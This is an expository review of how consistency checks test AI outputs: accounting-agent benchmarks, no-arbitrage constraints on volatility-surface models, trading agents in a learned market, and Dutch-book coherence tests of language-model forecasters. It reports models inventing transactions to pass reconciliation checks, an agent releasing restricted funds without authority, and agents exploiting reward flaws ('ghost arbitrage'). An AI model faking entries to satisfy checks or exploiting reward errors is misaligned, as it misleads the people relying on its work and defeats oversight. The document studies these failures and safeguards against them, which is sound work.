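More often, the best models found the right documents and then misused them. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models and found that reasoning errors were the main cause of 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. The books can still balance after such a release, because it moves money between two categories. Mercor, which led the project, adds in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that a model may identify a discrepancy early and then omit or contradict it in its final journal entry.

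Companies that sell accounting software report higher scores on their own tests. GPT-5.4 led DualEntry's benchmark in March 2026 with 77.3% on 101 tasks, IT Brief UK reported. By August, Grok 4.5 had reached 84.2%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*. These averages can hide weak results on some types of task. DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*, from April, reported accuracy above 90% on structured tasks but only 50% to 62% on complex workflows.

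Models have improved considerably at classifying transactions. In 2025, the software company Digits found that no general-purpose model exceeded 70% accuracy, according to Public Accountant. In a later edition of the test, the best general-purpose models scored about 81% at the first attempt and overtook outsourced human accountants (Insightful Accountant, *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark*). The two editions used different transactions, so the 11-point gain is approximate.

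None of these tests repeats AccountingBench. Each company in APEX-Accounting is fixed at a single month-end, so it can't show whether newer models would still let errors build up over a year or invent transactions when a reconciliation fails.

### Evidence that the model cannot change

Accountants guard against plugs by checking individual entries, not just totals, against evidence from outside the books. Suppose a company makes 200 payments in a month. Comparing the closing cash balance with the bank statement gives one equation, so by the rule in the first section, the 200 amounts can be wrong in 199 independent ways. Matching each payment to its own line on the statement gives 200 equations, which fix every amount. In the small company's books, the false customer payment and the invented expense cancel in the total, but neither would have a matching line on the statement.

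A bank statement covers only the cash side of each entry. In one AccountingBench error, Claude classified a web-hosting bill as a software subscription rather than as a direct cost of providing the company's service, but the amount still matched the bank's record. To catch the error, a reviewer needs the invoice and knowledge of how the company uses the hosting. Similarly, the manufacturer's currency loss depends on the exchange-rate notice. The wrong citations in FinBalance are therefore a practical problem, because a reviewer who opens the cited document won't find support for the entry.

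The model also needs a legitimate way to leave a difference unresolved. In one task from *OfficeTown* (2026), a set of simulated office jobs for AI agents, the agent must reconcile customer deposits, card payments and supplier credits, explain the differences that remain, and list the evidence needed before anyone makes an adjustment. In AccountingBench, by contrast, the models had to pass the checks to continue, and some did so by inventing transactions.

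The other safeguard is separation of duties, meaning the person who records transactions does not approve the reconciliation. Nick Leeson could hide his losses at Barings partly because he ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. The same principle applies to an AI agent that can both write ledger entries and decide whether a difference has been explained. AccountAgent's access rules prevent any single role from both recording and approving a transaction, and the system logs who did what and when. A company could go further and let the agent propose an adjustment but not post it until someone else has compared it with the bank statement and invoices.

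A second AI agent can do this review, but giving it a different role does not make its errors independent of the first agent's. If both use the same model, they may misread a contract in the same way. The reviewer should at least get the original documents rather than the first agent's summary, which might leave out the rate notice or the expired certificate.

People can also review AI bookkeeping and still save time. Murray (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster. Public Accountant reports that they saved 7.5 days per monthly close with no loss of quality. Those accountants used the software as an assistant, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an agent closed the books alone.

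## No-arbitrage conditions on option prices

Unlike accounting identities, no-arbitrage conditions on option prices are mostly inequalities, so a wide range of prices satisfies them, including many that are badly wrong.

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share on a set date at a fixed price, the strike. If the strike is 100 and the share ends at 115, the option pays 15, because the owner can buy the share for 100 and sell it for 115. If the share ends below 100, the option pays nothing. Traders who find an arbitrage (a riskless profit) exploit it until prices adjust, so if a model's prices allow a large arbitrage, at least one of those prices is almost certainly wrong.

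Traders usually quote an option's implied volatility instead of its price. Volatility measures how much the share price moves, and a volatility of 20% means that the return over a year has a standard deviation of roughly 20%. The Black–Scholes formula calculates an option's price from the share price, the strike, the time to expiry, the interest rate and the volatility. Traders can observe all of these directly except the volatility, so they solve for the volatility that gives the market price. For example, if the share costs 100, the interest rate is zero and the share pays no dividends (as in all the examples below), a one-year call with a strike of 100 costs 7.97 at a volatility of 20% and 15.85 at 40%.

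An implied volatility surface gives the implied volatility of options at every maturity (time to expiry) and moneyness (strike divided by share price). Many of these options rarely trade, so banks use models to fill in the gaps. They also use models to forecast the surface or generate scenarios for measuring risk.

### The static conditions

An arbitrage is static if a trader can set it up entirely at today's prices. One condition for ruling out such trades is that call prices do not rise with the strike. A call with a higher strike never pays more than one with a lower strike, so if it costs more, a trader can sell it, buy the lower-strike call and keep the difference.

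Call prices must also be convex in the strike. With equally spaced strikes, the middle price can't exceed the average of the other two. Suppose a model prices one-year calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 at 12, 8 and 2. These prices fall as the strike rises, but 8 is more than the average of 12 and 2. A trader can buy one call at 90, sell two at 100 and buy one at 110, which costs 12 − 16 + 2 = −2, so the trader receives 2. At expiry this position, called a butterfly, pays up to 10 if the share is between 90 and 110, and otherwise nothing. Its cost reflects the probability that the share ends near 100, so a negative cost implies a negative probability.

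The check does not show which price is wrong. Lowering the middle price to 7, raising the first to 14, or raising the last to 4 would remove the arbitrage.

The third condition is that total implied variance, the square of implied volatility multiplied by the time to expiry, must not fall as maturity increases at a fixed moneyness. A three-month option at 40% has a total variance of 0.4² × 0.25 = 0.04, and a one-year option at 18% has 0.0324, so this pair fails. With strikes of 100, the options cost 7.97 and 7.17. A trader could sell the three-month option, buy the one-year option and keep the difference of 0.80, because when the three-month option expires, the one-year option will be worth at least as much as the trader owes. Implied volatility itself may fall with maturity. For example, a one-year option at 25% would pass, with a total variance of 0.0625.

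A surface can pass all three tests and still be far from the true one. Suppose the true volatility is 20% at every strike and maturity, and a model outputs 40% for all of them. Black–Scholes prices with any constant volatility contain no arbitrage, so the model's surface passes.

| One-year call prices | Strike 90 | Strike 100 | Strike 110 | Cost of butterfly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prices (20% volatility) | 13.59 | 7.97 | 4.29 | 1.95 |
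| Model with 40% volatility | 20.57 | 15.85 | 12.11 | 0.98 |
| Prices with an arbitrage | 12 | 8 | 2 | −2 |

The prices that allow arbitrage are all within 2.3 of the true ones, while those that pass the no-arbitrage conditions are all at least 6.9 too high. This can happen because the conditions compare option prices with each other, not with how much the share actually moves.

No-arbitrage conditions also apply to only one moment at a time. A model that outputs a flat volatility surface of 20% on Monday, 40% on Tuesday and 20% on Wednesday satisfies them every day. For this reason, *Diffusion models for dynamic volatility surface generation and data-driven hedging* (2026) also requires each generated surface to follow realistically from the ones before it.

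### Penalties, repairs and tolerances

Many recent models turn the conditions into a penalty. *Universal Diffusion Models for Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) adds up the violations on a grid of maturities and strikes. For the butterfly condition, it subtracts the slope of the call price above each strike from the slope below it, and counts the result only if it is positive. If strikes and prices are fractions of the share price, the slopes between the prices of 12, 8 and 2 are −0.4 and −0.6, so the penalty is −0.4 − (−0.6) = 0.2.

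A total of zero means that the grid contains no such arbitrage. This is not enough to certify the whole surface, which must also meet conditions on extreme strikes, as *Latent-Space No-Arbitrage Geometry of Generative Models for Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) points out.

Some developers add the penalty to the training loss, while others deal with violations afterwards. According to *Decoupled Probabilistic Forecasting and Arbitrage-Aware Refinement of Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026), an earlier generator called VolGAN mainly deals with them by reweighting the scenarios it has produced. The paper's own system first forecasts many possible surfaces, then refines a representative one to reduce arbitrage.

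Penalising arbitrage during training can work well. In *Arbitrage-Aware Probabilistic Multi-Step Forecasting of Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026), 88.5% of the generated surfaces were free of arbitrage with a penalty and about 25% without one. Most of the violations were too small to matter to a trader, because traders buy at a slightly higher price than they can sell at. With the penalty, the average correction needed at a surface's worst point was 15% of half the gap between these prices. Without it, corrections were two to five times larger but still mostly less than half the gap. A program with zero tolerance would therefore reject about three-quarters of the surfaces generated without the penalty, mostly for violations too small to exploit.

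Small violations matter more if the surface is used for further calculations. Banks use it to derive "local volatility", which describes how volatility depends on the share price and the date, and then use local volatility to price more complex contracts. The formula divides the rate at which total variance grows with maturity by a quantity that the butterfly condition keeps positive. If total variance falls from 0.0400 to 0.0399 as maturity increases, the formula gives a negative squared volatility, which is impossible. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) therefore argues that the surface must satisfy the conditions exactly for this use.

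Some penalties are stricter than the no-arbitrage conditions. *Latent Flow Matching for Arbitrage-Aware Implied Volatility Surface Generation* (2026) penalises any fall in implied volatility with maturity, even one from 40% at three months to 25% at a year, which the third condition allows. Markets often show this pattern after a shock, when traders expect volatility to subside, so the penalty could make a model less accurate when accuracy matters most.

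### Whether fewer violations meant better prices

In *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints*, a University of Buenos Aires thesis, Rodriguez Manzi (2026) measured both no-arbitrage violations and accuracy for six neural networks of similar size. The networks filled in volatility surfaces, each a grid of 8 maturities and 25 strikes with 30% of the values missing. The surfaces were either synthetic, generated with the Heston model, a standard model of changing volatility, or real, taken from options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

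The table shows the three networks tested on both kinds of data, with and without a penalty for violating the butterfly condition. Errors are in percentage points of volatility.

| Network | Data | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Failed checks without penalty (%) | Failed checks with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Synthetic | 0.48 | 0.45 | 44.9 | 36.0 |
| CNN | Synthetic | 0.49 | 0.47 | 45.1 | 31.8 |
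| Transformer | Synthetic | 0.45 | 0.47 | 45.0 | 30.6 |
| U-Net | Real | 0.54 | 0.74 | 35.3 | 28.5 |
| CNN | Real | 0.52 | 0.66 | 33.4 | 24.2 |
| Transformer | Real | 0.54 | 0.67 | 42.3 | 21.6 |

On synthetic data, the penalty reduced violations with little or no loss of accuracy for these networks. The small gains are uncertain because each result comes from one training run. When Rodriguez Manzi averaged three runs, the U-Net's error was 0.44 both with and without the penalty. Of the other three networks, the error fell by 17% for one that had started with the largest error, rose by 14% for another and hardly changed for the third.

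On real data, the penalty raised all three networks' errors by 24% to 37%. Rodriguez Manzi suggests this happened because real surfaces are noisier and contain shapes that the penalty wrongly smooths away, and because there were fewer of them to train on.

Part of the problem may be the check itself, which tests whether total variance is convex in the logarithm of moneyness, not whether call prices are convex in the strike. Suppose the one-year volatilities at strikes of 90, 100 and 110 are 19%, 20% and 19%. Total variance is highest in the middle, so these volatilities fail the check. But the call prices are 13.26, 7.97 and 3.92, and the butterfly costs about 1.25, so there is no arbitrage among these options. With volatilities of 20%, 20% and 40% at the same strikes, total variance passes the convexity test, but the 110 call costs 12.11 and the 100 call costs only 7.97, which allows a riskless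 profit.

The true synthetic surfaces failed 8.6% of the butterfly checks even though the Heston model allows no arbitrage. Rodriguez Manzi attributes the failures to the grid spacing. However, points taken from a convex curve pass this test at any spacing, so either the true curves weren't convex or they were calculated with numerical errors. In both cases, the failures are false alarms. *Forecasting implied volatility surface with generative diffusion models* (2025) penalises implied volatilities that aren't convex in moneyness instead of working with option prices, because this is often more convenient.

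The thesis also compares the networks with SVI, a formula commonly fitted to each maturity separately. SVI passed essentially every butterfly check on the synthetic surfaces because its curves are convex by construction. But its error was 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the best network, and on real data its error was about twice that of the networks. Selecting the method with the fewest violations would therefore have produced less accurate prices.

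No-arbitrage checks sometimes cannot help choose between models. Both networks in *A Geometry-Aware Residual Correction of Hagan's SABR Implied Volatility Formula* (2026) passed the maturity and butterfly conditions on the test grid.

### Trading agents in a learned market

Small violations in a model's output can cause larger problems if another system learns to exploit them. *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2025) studies this in an artificial market. A generator simulates changing volatility and replaces each surface with the nearest one that satisfies the no-arbitrage conditions, so the true market always obeys them. A neural network then learns to predict the next surface from recent ones. Its training minimises squared error without enforcing the conditions, so some of its predictions violate them. The trading agents learn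 and trade only in the market this network predicts.

The law penalty measures how far a surface is from obeying the conditions. If w is the list of total variances on the grid and Π(w) is the nearest list that satisfies every condition, the penalty is

L(w) = ½ |w − Π(w)|²

Zhang also splits an agent's profit into two parts. The lawful part is the profit that the same trades would make at the prices given by Π(w). The rest, which Zhang calls ghost arbitrage, exists only because the learned market breaks the no-arbitrage conditions.

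The earlier pair of options has total variances of 0.04 at three months and 0.0324 at one year. The nearest pair that satisfies the maturity condition has a total variance of 0.0362 at both maturities, so the penalty is ½ × (0.0038² + 0.0038²), or about 0.000014. An agent that sells the three-month option and buys the one-year option at the original prices gains about 0.8. With both variances at 0.0362, each option costs 7.58 and the same trade gains nothing, so the entire 0.8 is ghost arbitrage.

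The lawful part of the profit can also be false. Suppose the true volatility surface stays at 20% but the learned market predicts a jump to a flat 40%. An agent that buys the one-year call with a strike of 100 for 7.97 then appears to make 7.88. The split counts this false profit as lawful because the predicted surface satisfies every condition.

### Three theorems about the agents

Zhang's first theorem concerns agents trained on profit alone. It assumes that some simple strategy makes a lawful profit within ε of the highest lawful profit any agent could make. If that strategy makes a lawful profit of 10 and ε is 1, no agent can lawfully make more than 11, so an agent that makes 14 must owe at least 3 to ghost arbitrage. This follows directly from Zhang's split of profit into lawful profit and ghost arbitrage. The theorem also covers agents whose lawful profit is at a peak. Small changes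 to such an agent barely affect its lawful profit, so training mainly increases ghost arbitrage.

The second theorem concerns agents whose reward is P − λL, where P is profit, L is now the agent's average law penalty and λ is the weight on that penalty. Let P₁ and L₁ belong to the best agent at a weight of λ₁, and P₂ and L₂ to the best agent at a higher weight, λ₂. Each agent is the best for its own weight, so

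P₁ − λ₁L₁ ≥ P₂ − λ₁L₂

P₂ − λ₂L₂ ≥ P₁ − λ₂L₁

Adding these gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(L₁ − L₂) ≥ 0, so L₁ ≥ L₂, and the first inequality then gives P₁ ≥ P₂. Raising the weight therefore never increases the best agent's violations or its profit. This part of the result requires training to find the best agent for each weight, but it doesn't require Zhang's assumption that the set of possible trade-offs between profit and penalty is convex.

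The third theorem, the no-free-lunch result in the title, states that no agent can beat the profit of the best simple strategy by more than ε without doing worse on at least one measure of lawfulness. Besides the assumption about simple strategies, it assumes that an agent can gain extra ghost arbitrage only by doing worse on one of these measures, which is already most of the conclusion. The main text states this assumption with the inequality reversed, setting a minimum ghost profit for a given penalty when the proof needs a minimum penalty for a given ghost profit. The appendix uses a different version that supports the proof.

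### What the agents did

Zhang trained agents with five different weights on the law penalty. Zhang trained another agent on profit alone but used the law measures to choose which saved version to keep. Zhang compared the agents with strategies that made no trades, traded at random or followed the trend in volatility. A shock then quadrupled long-term variance and doubled the short-term component. In the last column, a higher number is supposed to mean that the shock made violations worse.

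| Strategy | Mean profit per step | Mean law penalty | Shock index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, profit only (λ = 0) | −0.0022 | 0.0070 | 1.27 |
| Agent, λ = 5 | −0.0202 | 0.0065 | 2.07 |
| Agent, λ = 10 | −0.0175 | 0.0037 | 2.81 |
| Agent, λ = 20 | −0.0204 | 0.0040 | 3.07 |
| Agent, λ = 40 | −0.0092 | 0.0047 | 0.84 |
| Agent chosen by law measures | −0.0223 | 0.0079 | 2.04 |
| Never trading | 0.0191 | 0.0055 | 0.00 |
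| Random trading | 0.0099 | 0.0055 | 1.21 |
| Following the trend | 0.0146 | 0.0053 | 0.00 |

Every agent lost money on average, while every simple strategy made a profit. All the agents also had a higher shock index than the simple strategies, except that the agent with λ = 40 had a lower index than random trading. Zhang concludes that adding a verifiable penalty to the reward is not enough to make agents respect the laws.

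However, the penalty did reduce violations. The agent with λ = 10 had the lowest mean penalty of any strategy, about half that of the profit-only agent. This contradicts Zhang's claim that simple strategies beat every agent when both profit and lawfulness count, because no simple strategy had a penalty as low as this agent's.

The shock index is also doubtful. Zhang defines it as the increase in the mean law penalty under the shock, divided by the size of the shock. The published penalties rose by 0.0011 for following the trend and by about 0.0002 for never trading, random trading, the profit-only agent and a separately reported penalised agent. The trend strategy should therefore have by far the highest index, but its published values are 0 and 0.38.

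Profits in bad times are better evidence that the agents were fragile. The shock lowered average profit in the worst 5% of steps by 0.016 for that penalised agent and 0.015 for the profit-only agent. The drop was 0.014 for random trading, 0.007 for following the trend and zero for never trading.

### Agents that should have stopped trading

The losses suggest that training failed, rather than that the agents successfully exploited a flawed reward. Every agent could have held no position. The profit-only agent would have earned 0.0191 per step that way, but it lost 0.0022. With λ = 20, the agent's average reward was −0.0204 − 20 × 0.0040, or about −0.100, while never trading would have scored about −0.091. Never trading also scored better at λ = 5 and λ = 10. Only the agent with λ = 40 did slightly better than never trading on its own reward, with −0.199 against −0.201.

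In the digit-replacement experiment described earlier, by contrast, the reward rose to nearly its maximum while accuracy collapsed. Zhang's first theorem covers agents that earn more than the simple strategies, and none of these agents did. The tables also don't report how much of each agent's profit came from ghost arbitrage, so they don't show that any agent exploited it.

The profit from never trading raises questions about the market itself. Zhang attributes the profit to the initial portfolio, such as an option that the trader has already sold. Selling options often earns a steady income, but a jump in volatility normally causes losses. But never trading earned 0.0193 per step even after the shock, and 0.0139 in its worst 5% of steps. A position that makes money even in its worst steps looks like an arbitrage, unless the reward includes a fixed payment or leaves out a cost. Static conditions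 don't rule this out, because they only compare prices at one moment. The agents may therefore have lost money mainly by disturbing an already profitable position.

Zhang trained each agent once, on synthetic data, and describes the results as a case study. Repeating the training would show whether the losses are typical. Running the trained agents in the true market, which is available because the data are synthetic, would test more directly whether they exploit the learned market's errors. An agent that made much more in the learned market than in the true one would be exploiting those errors, whether or not they broke a law.

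### The check, the soft penalty or the learned market

Each part of the set-up has its own weakness. The check correctly gives zero penalty to every surface in its admissible set, but that set includes the surface with the false jump to 40%.

If the check is a soft penalty, which an agent can outweigh with enough profit, the agent may keep violating the conditions slightly. Zhang proves that ghost arbitrage can grow at most in proportion to the distance d from the admissible set. Suppose it does grow in proportion and earns cd. With a penalty of λd²/2, the agent gains most at d = c/λ. A larger λ shrinks the violation but never eliminates it, because a small enough violation always earns more than the penalty takes away.

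The violations come from the learned market, and penalising the agents does not correct its predictions. Zhang describes the market in one place as predicting surfaces from past surfaces alone, and in another as also using the agent's trades. If trades had no influence, the law penalty would be the same whatever the agent did, and no penalty weight could change its behaviour. The penalties in the table differ, which suggests that trades had some influence. But every agent learned in the same kind of unconstrained market, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the trouble came from the market and how much from the soft penalty.

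### Hard constraints and projection

Zhang proposes projection, which replaces each predicted surface w with Π(w), the nearest surface that satisfies the conditions. If the agent sees only projected surfaces, ghost arbitrage is zero by definition, so there is nothing to penalise. Zhang also suggests limiting agents to simple trading rules with a few adjustable numbers, which would give them less freedom to exploit the market's errors. The paper tests neither proposal.

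If the admissible set is convex and contains the true surface, projecting a prediction onto the set never moves it further from the truth. Suppose the true volatility is 20%, so the total variances are 0.01 at three months and 0.04 at one year. A prediction of 0.04 and 0.0324 is 0.031 away from the true pair. Projection changes both values to 0.0362 and reduces the distance to 0.026. A soft penalty does not guarantee that predictions will move no further from the truth, and on the real SPY surfaces it made the networks less accurate.

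But the projected prediction is still far from the truth, and projection would leave a flat surface of 40% unchanged. An agent could keep exploiting such errors. Projection also removes a warning sign, as the water-budget corrector did in the climate model, so developers should record how far it moves each surface.

The guarantee depends on having the right admissible set. Zhang treats the butterfly condition as a linear rule for total variance, and argues in the appendix that convex call prices imply convex total variance. The example with volatilities of 19%, 20% and 19% is a counterexample, and projecting it onto Zhang's set would alter prices that contain no arbitrage. Projecting the call prices instead would avoid this, since the conditions on them are linear. Even then, recorded market prices often contain small violations, so projecting a prediction onto the admissible set could move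 it slightly further from quoted prices.

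## Probability rules and betting losses as tests of AI forecasters

A program can already test whether a set of forecasts about 2028 obeys the rules of probability, even though nobody can yet score them for accuracy. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance of not winning. The two must add to 100%, so at least one is wrong.

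This is also a no-arbitrage condition, like those on option prices. Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor can sell the model both tickets, for $0.50 and $0.60, pay out $1 whoever wins, and keep $0.10. Philosophers and economists call a set of bets that makes a profit in every outcome a Dutch book.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a program searches all possible bets and finds no Dutch book, no other test of the same answers can show that they break the rules of probability. But coherent answers can still be wrong. A model that gives 90% for rain and 10% for no rain is coherent even if the true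 chance of rain is 20%.

### Measuring the sure profit

Models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so a check must tolerate small violations, which requires a way to measure them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine an automated market whose prices start at the model's probabilities. A bettor who moves a price from F to p receives log p − log F if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it does not. Their arbitrage measure is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices for a group of related questions.

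In the election example, the bettor moves the prices from 0.5 and 0.6 to p and 1 − p. The total profit is

2 log p − log(0.5 × 0.4) if the candidate wins

2 log(1 − p) − log(0.5 × 0.6) if the candidate does not win

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two profits, and it is largest when they are equal. They are equal at p = √0.2/(√0.2 + √0.3), or 0.449, where the profit is −2 log(√0.2 + √0.3), or about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues use this example to set their tolerance, so a group of forecasts fails if its measure is 0.01 or more. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 score 0.0001. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, as in the example, but they score 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

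The bettor's profit is also the improvement in the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. Replacing 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.449 and 0.551 therefore improves the total score of the two forecasts by 0.01 whatever happens, but it doesn't improve both scores. If the candidate wins, the score for the first question falls by 0.107 and the score for the second rises by 0.117.

### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

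Paleka and colleagues wrote ten checks and tested them on forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions had known outcomes, so the researchers could also calculate each forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

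The table shows whether a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question would pass each check. The last two columns give the correlation between forecasters' violations and their Brier scores. A high correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Always 0.5 | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
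| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same in other words | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | The larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
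| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

A forecaster that always answers 0.5 uses no information about the world, but it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the But check because 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5, and it fails Cond and CondCond because 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 are not 0.5. On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy. On the site questions, Cond and CondCond had the highest correlations, and the But check had a lower one. Forecasters that hedge towards 0.5 may do well on the other seven checks without being accurate, which could explain part of this pattern.

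A forecaster with coherent but false beliefs passes all ten tests. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

Averaged over all ten checks, the correlation with Brier scores was 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models that involves no forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores, so the consistency checks did only slightly better. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

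### Repairing the forecasts

Since the bettor's new prices are consistent, Paleka and colleagues tried using them as forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a model a question and some logically related ones, finds the bettor's best prices and returns the new price for the original question. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini with the Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks, and repeated the repair up to four times.

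The repair made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Some inconsistency remained even on the targeted checks. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Repairing the first forecast with the second gives about 0.55, and repairing the second with the third gives about 0.65, so the first two still differ by 0.1.

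The lack of improvement in accuracy is less surprising given that the repair only combines several answers from the same model, without new evidence. If the model has misjudged a candidate's chances, it has probably done so in all of those answers.

### Training on real outcomes

If accurate forecasters tend to be more consistent, training a model for accuracy might also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They rewarded the model based on the real outcomes, not on consistency. The trained model predicted later events more accurately.

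They then ran the ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. The average arbitrage measure fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. (The paper's main text gives a fall of 44%, which does not match its detailed results.) Violations of the And check fell by 75% and of the Consequence check by 67%, but violations of the Negation check rose by 46%. Violations of Cond and CondCond, which had tracked accuracy well across forecasters, fell by only 15% and 3%.

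Anyone judging this training by the Negation check would have concluded that it made the model worse. Chandak and colleagues do not explain the rise. Most of the training questions asked for a name or a place, so the model had little practice giving probabilities for an event and its opposite.

### Dutch books for recent models

Andrews and Sarkar replaced a list of separate checks with a search for the best Dutch book. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share and asked about the next day's return. They divided possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. Combining the ranges gives 14 events, such as "in the first or third range", and they asked about each in a separate conversation.

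The probabilities of the four ranges determine all 14 answers. Because these probabilities must add up to 1, three of them are enough to fix a coherent set of answers. The 14 answers must therefore satisfy 11 independent equations, and they can be wrong in three independent ways without violating any of them.

A program finds the Dutch book by linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It chooses a stake for each event to maximise the profit in the worst outcome, with the total staked limited to 1. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrower ranges and sells a third on the wider one makes (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3,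 or about 0.011, whatever happens. On this scale the election forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 would score 0.05, so scores on it are not comparable with those of Paleka and colleagues.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of almost 100. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures produced similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, which would distort their accuracy scores.

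Brier scores varied so little partly because daily returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster could give the bell curve's frequencies for every share without looking at the share's history. Those forecasts would allow no Dutch book, so the forecaster would rank first for coherence, but its expected Brier score would be about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range.

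The wording of the question also made a large difference. With GPT-OSS-120B, adding irrelevant remarks could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. One of the most harmful was the user saying that their gut feeling was around 70%, though they knew little about forecasting. Adding a real news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent.

When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one conversation, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. A model given all the questions together can make its answers consistent, so the check is more informative when the model answers each question separately.

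### Testing choices as well as probabilities

Andrews derives similar penalties for a model's choices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8 and had $2 left over. If having more is better, no fixed set of preferences explains both choices.

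The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices like these are consistent with maximising some measure of satisfaction if and only if they contain no such contradictions. The penalty is the fraction by which a tester would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction, which is 0.2 here. Andrews also proposes a penalty for testing beliefs and preferences together, based on a model's choices between investments that pay off in different circumstances.

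A model's choices can be consistent and still terrible. A model that always spends its whole budget on a useless product would have a penalty of zero. Andrews therefore proposes using the penalties for measurement and alongside other training goals, but not as the only goal.

### Finding a model's doubtful answers

A user often wants to know which of a model's answers to distrust, rather than which model to choose. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this with problems whose correct probabilities a program could calculate. In one, several news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. One of the sources, a newspaper, has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These numbers satisfy the law of total probability:

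0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked seven recent models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations and compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the other answers. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The average residual was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

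Within each model, answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with residuals above 0.5 had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with residuals of at most 0.1. This link is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.5, their errors must add up to at least 0.5.

Answers with small residuals could still be wrong. Direct answers with residuals of at most 0.1 had average errors between 0.21 and 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error came from problems that used words such as "usually", which a model can reasonably translate into different numbers.

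A large residual also doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the calculated estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The two hydrogen meters in the ammonia plant posed the same problem.

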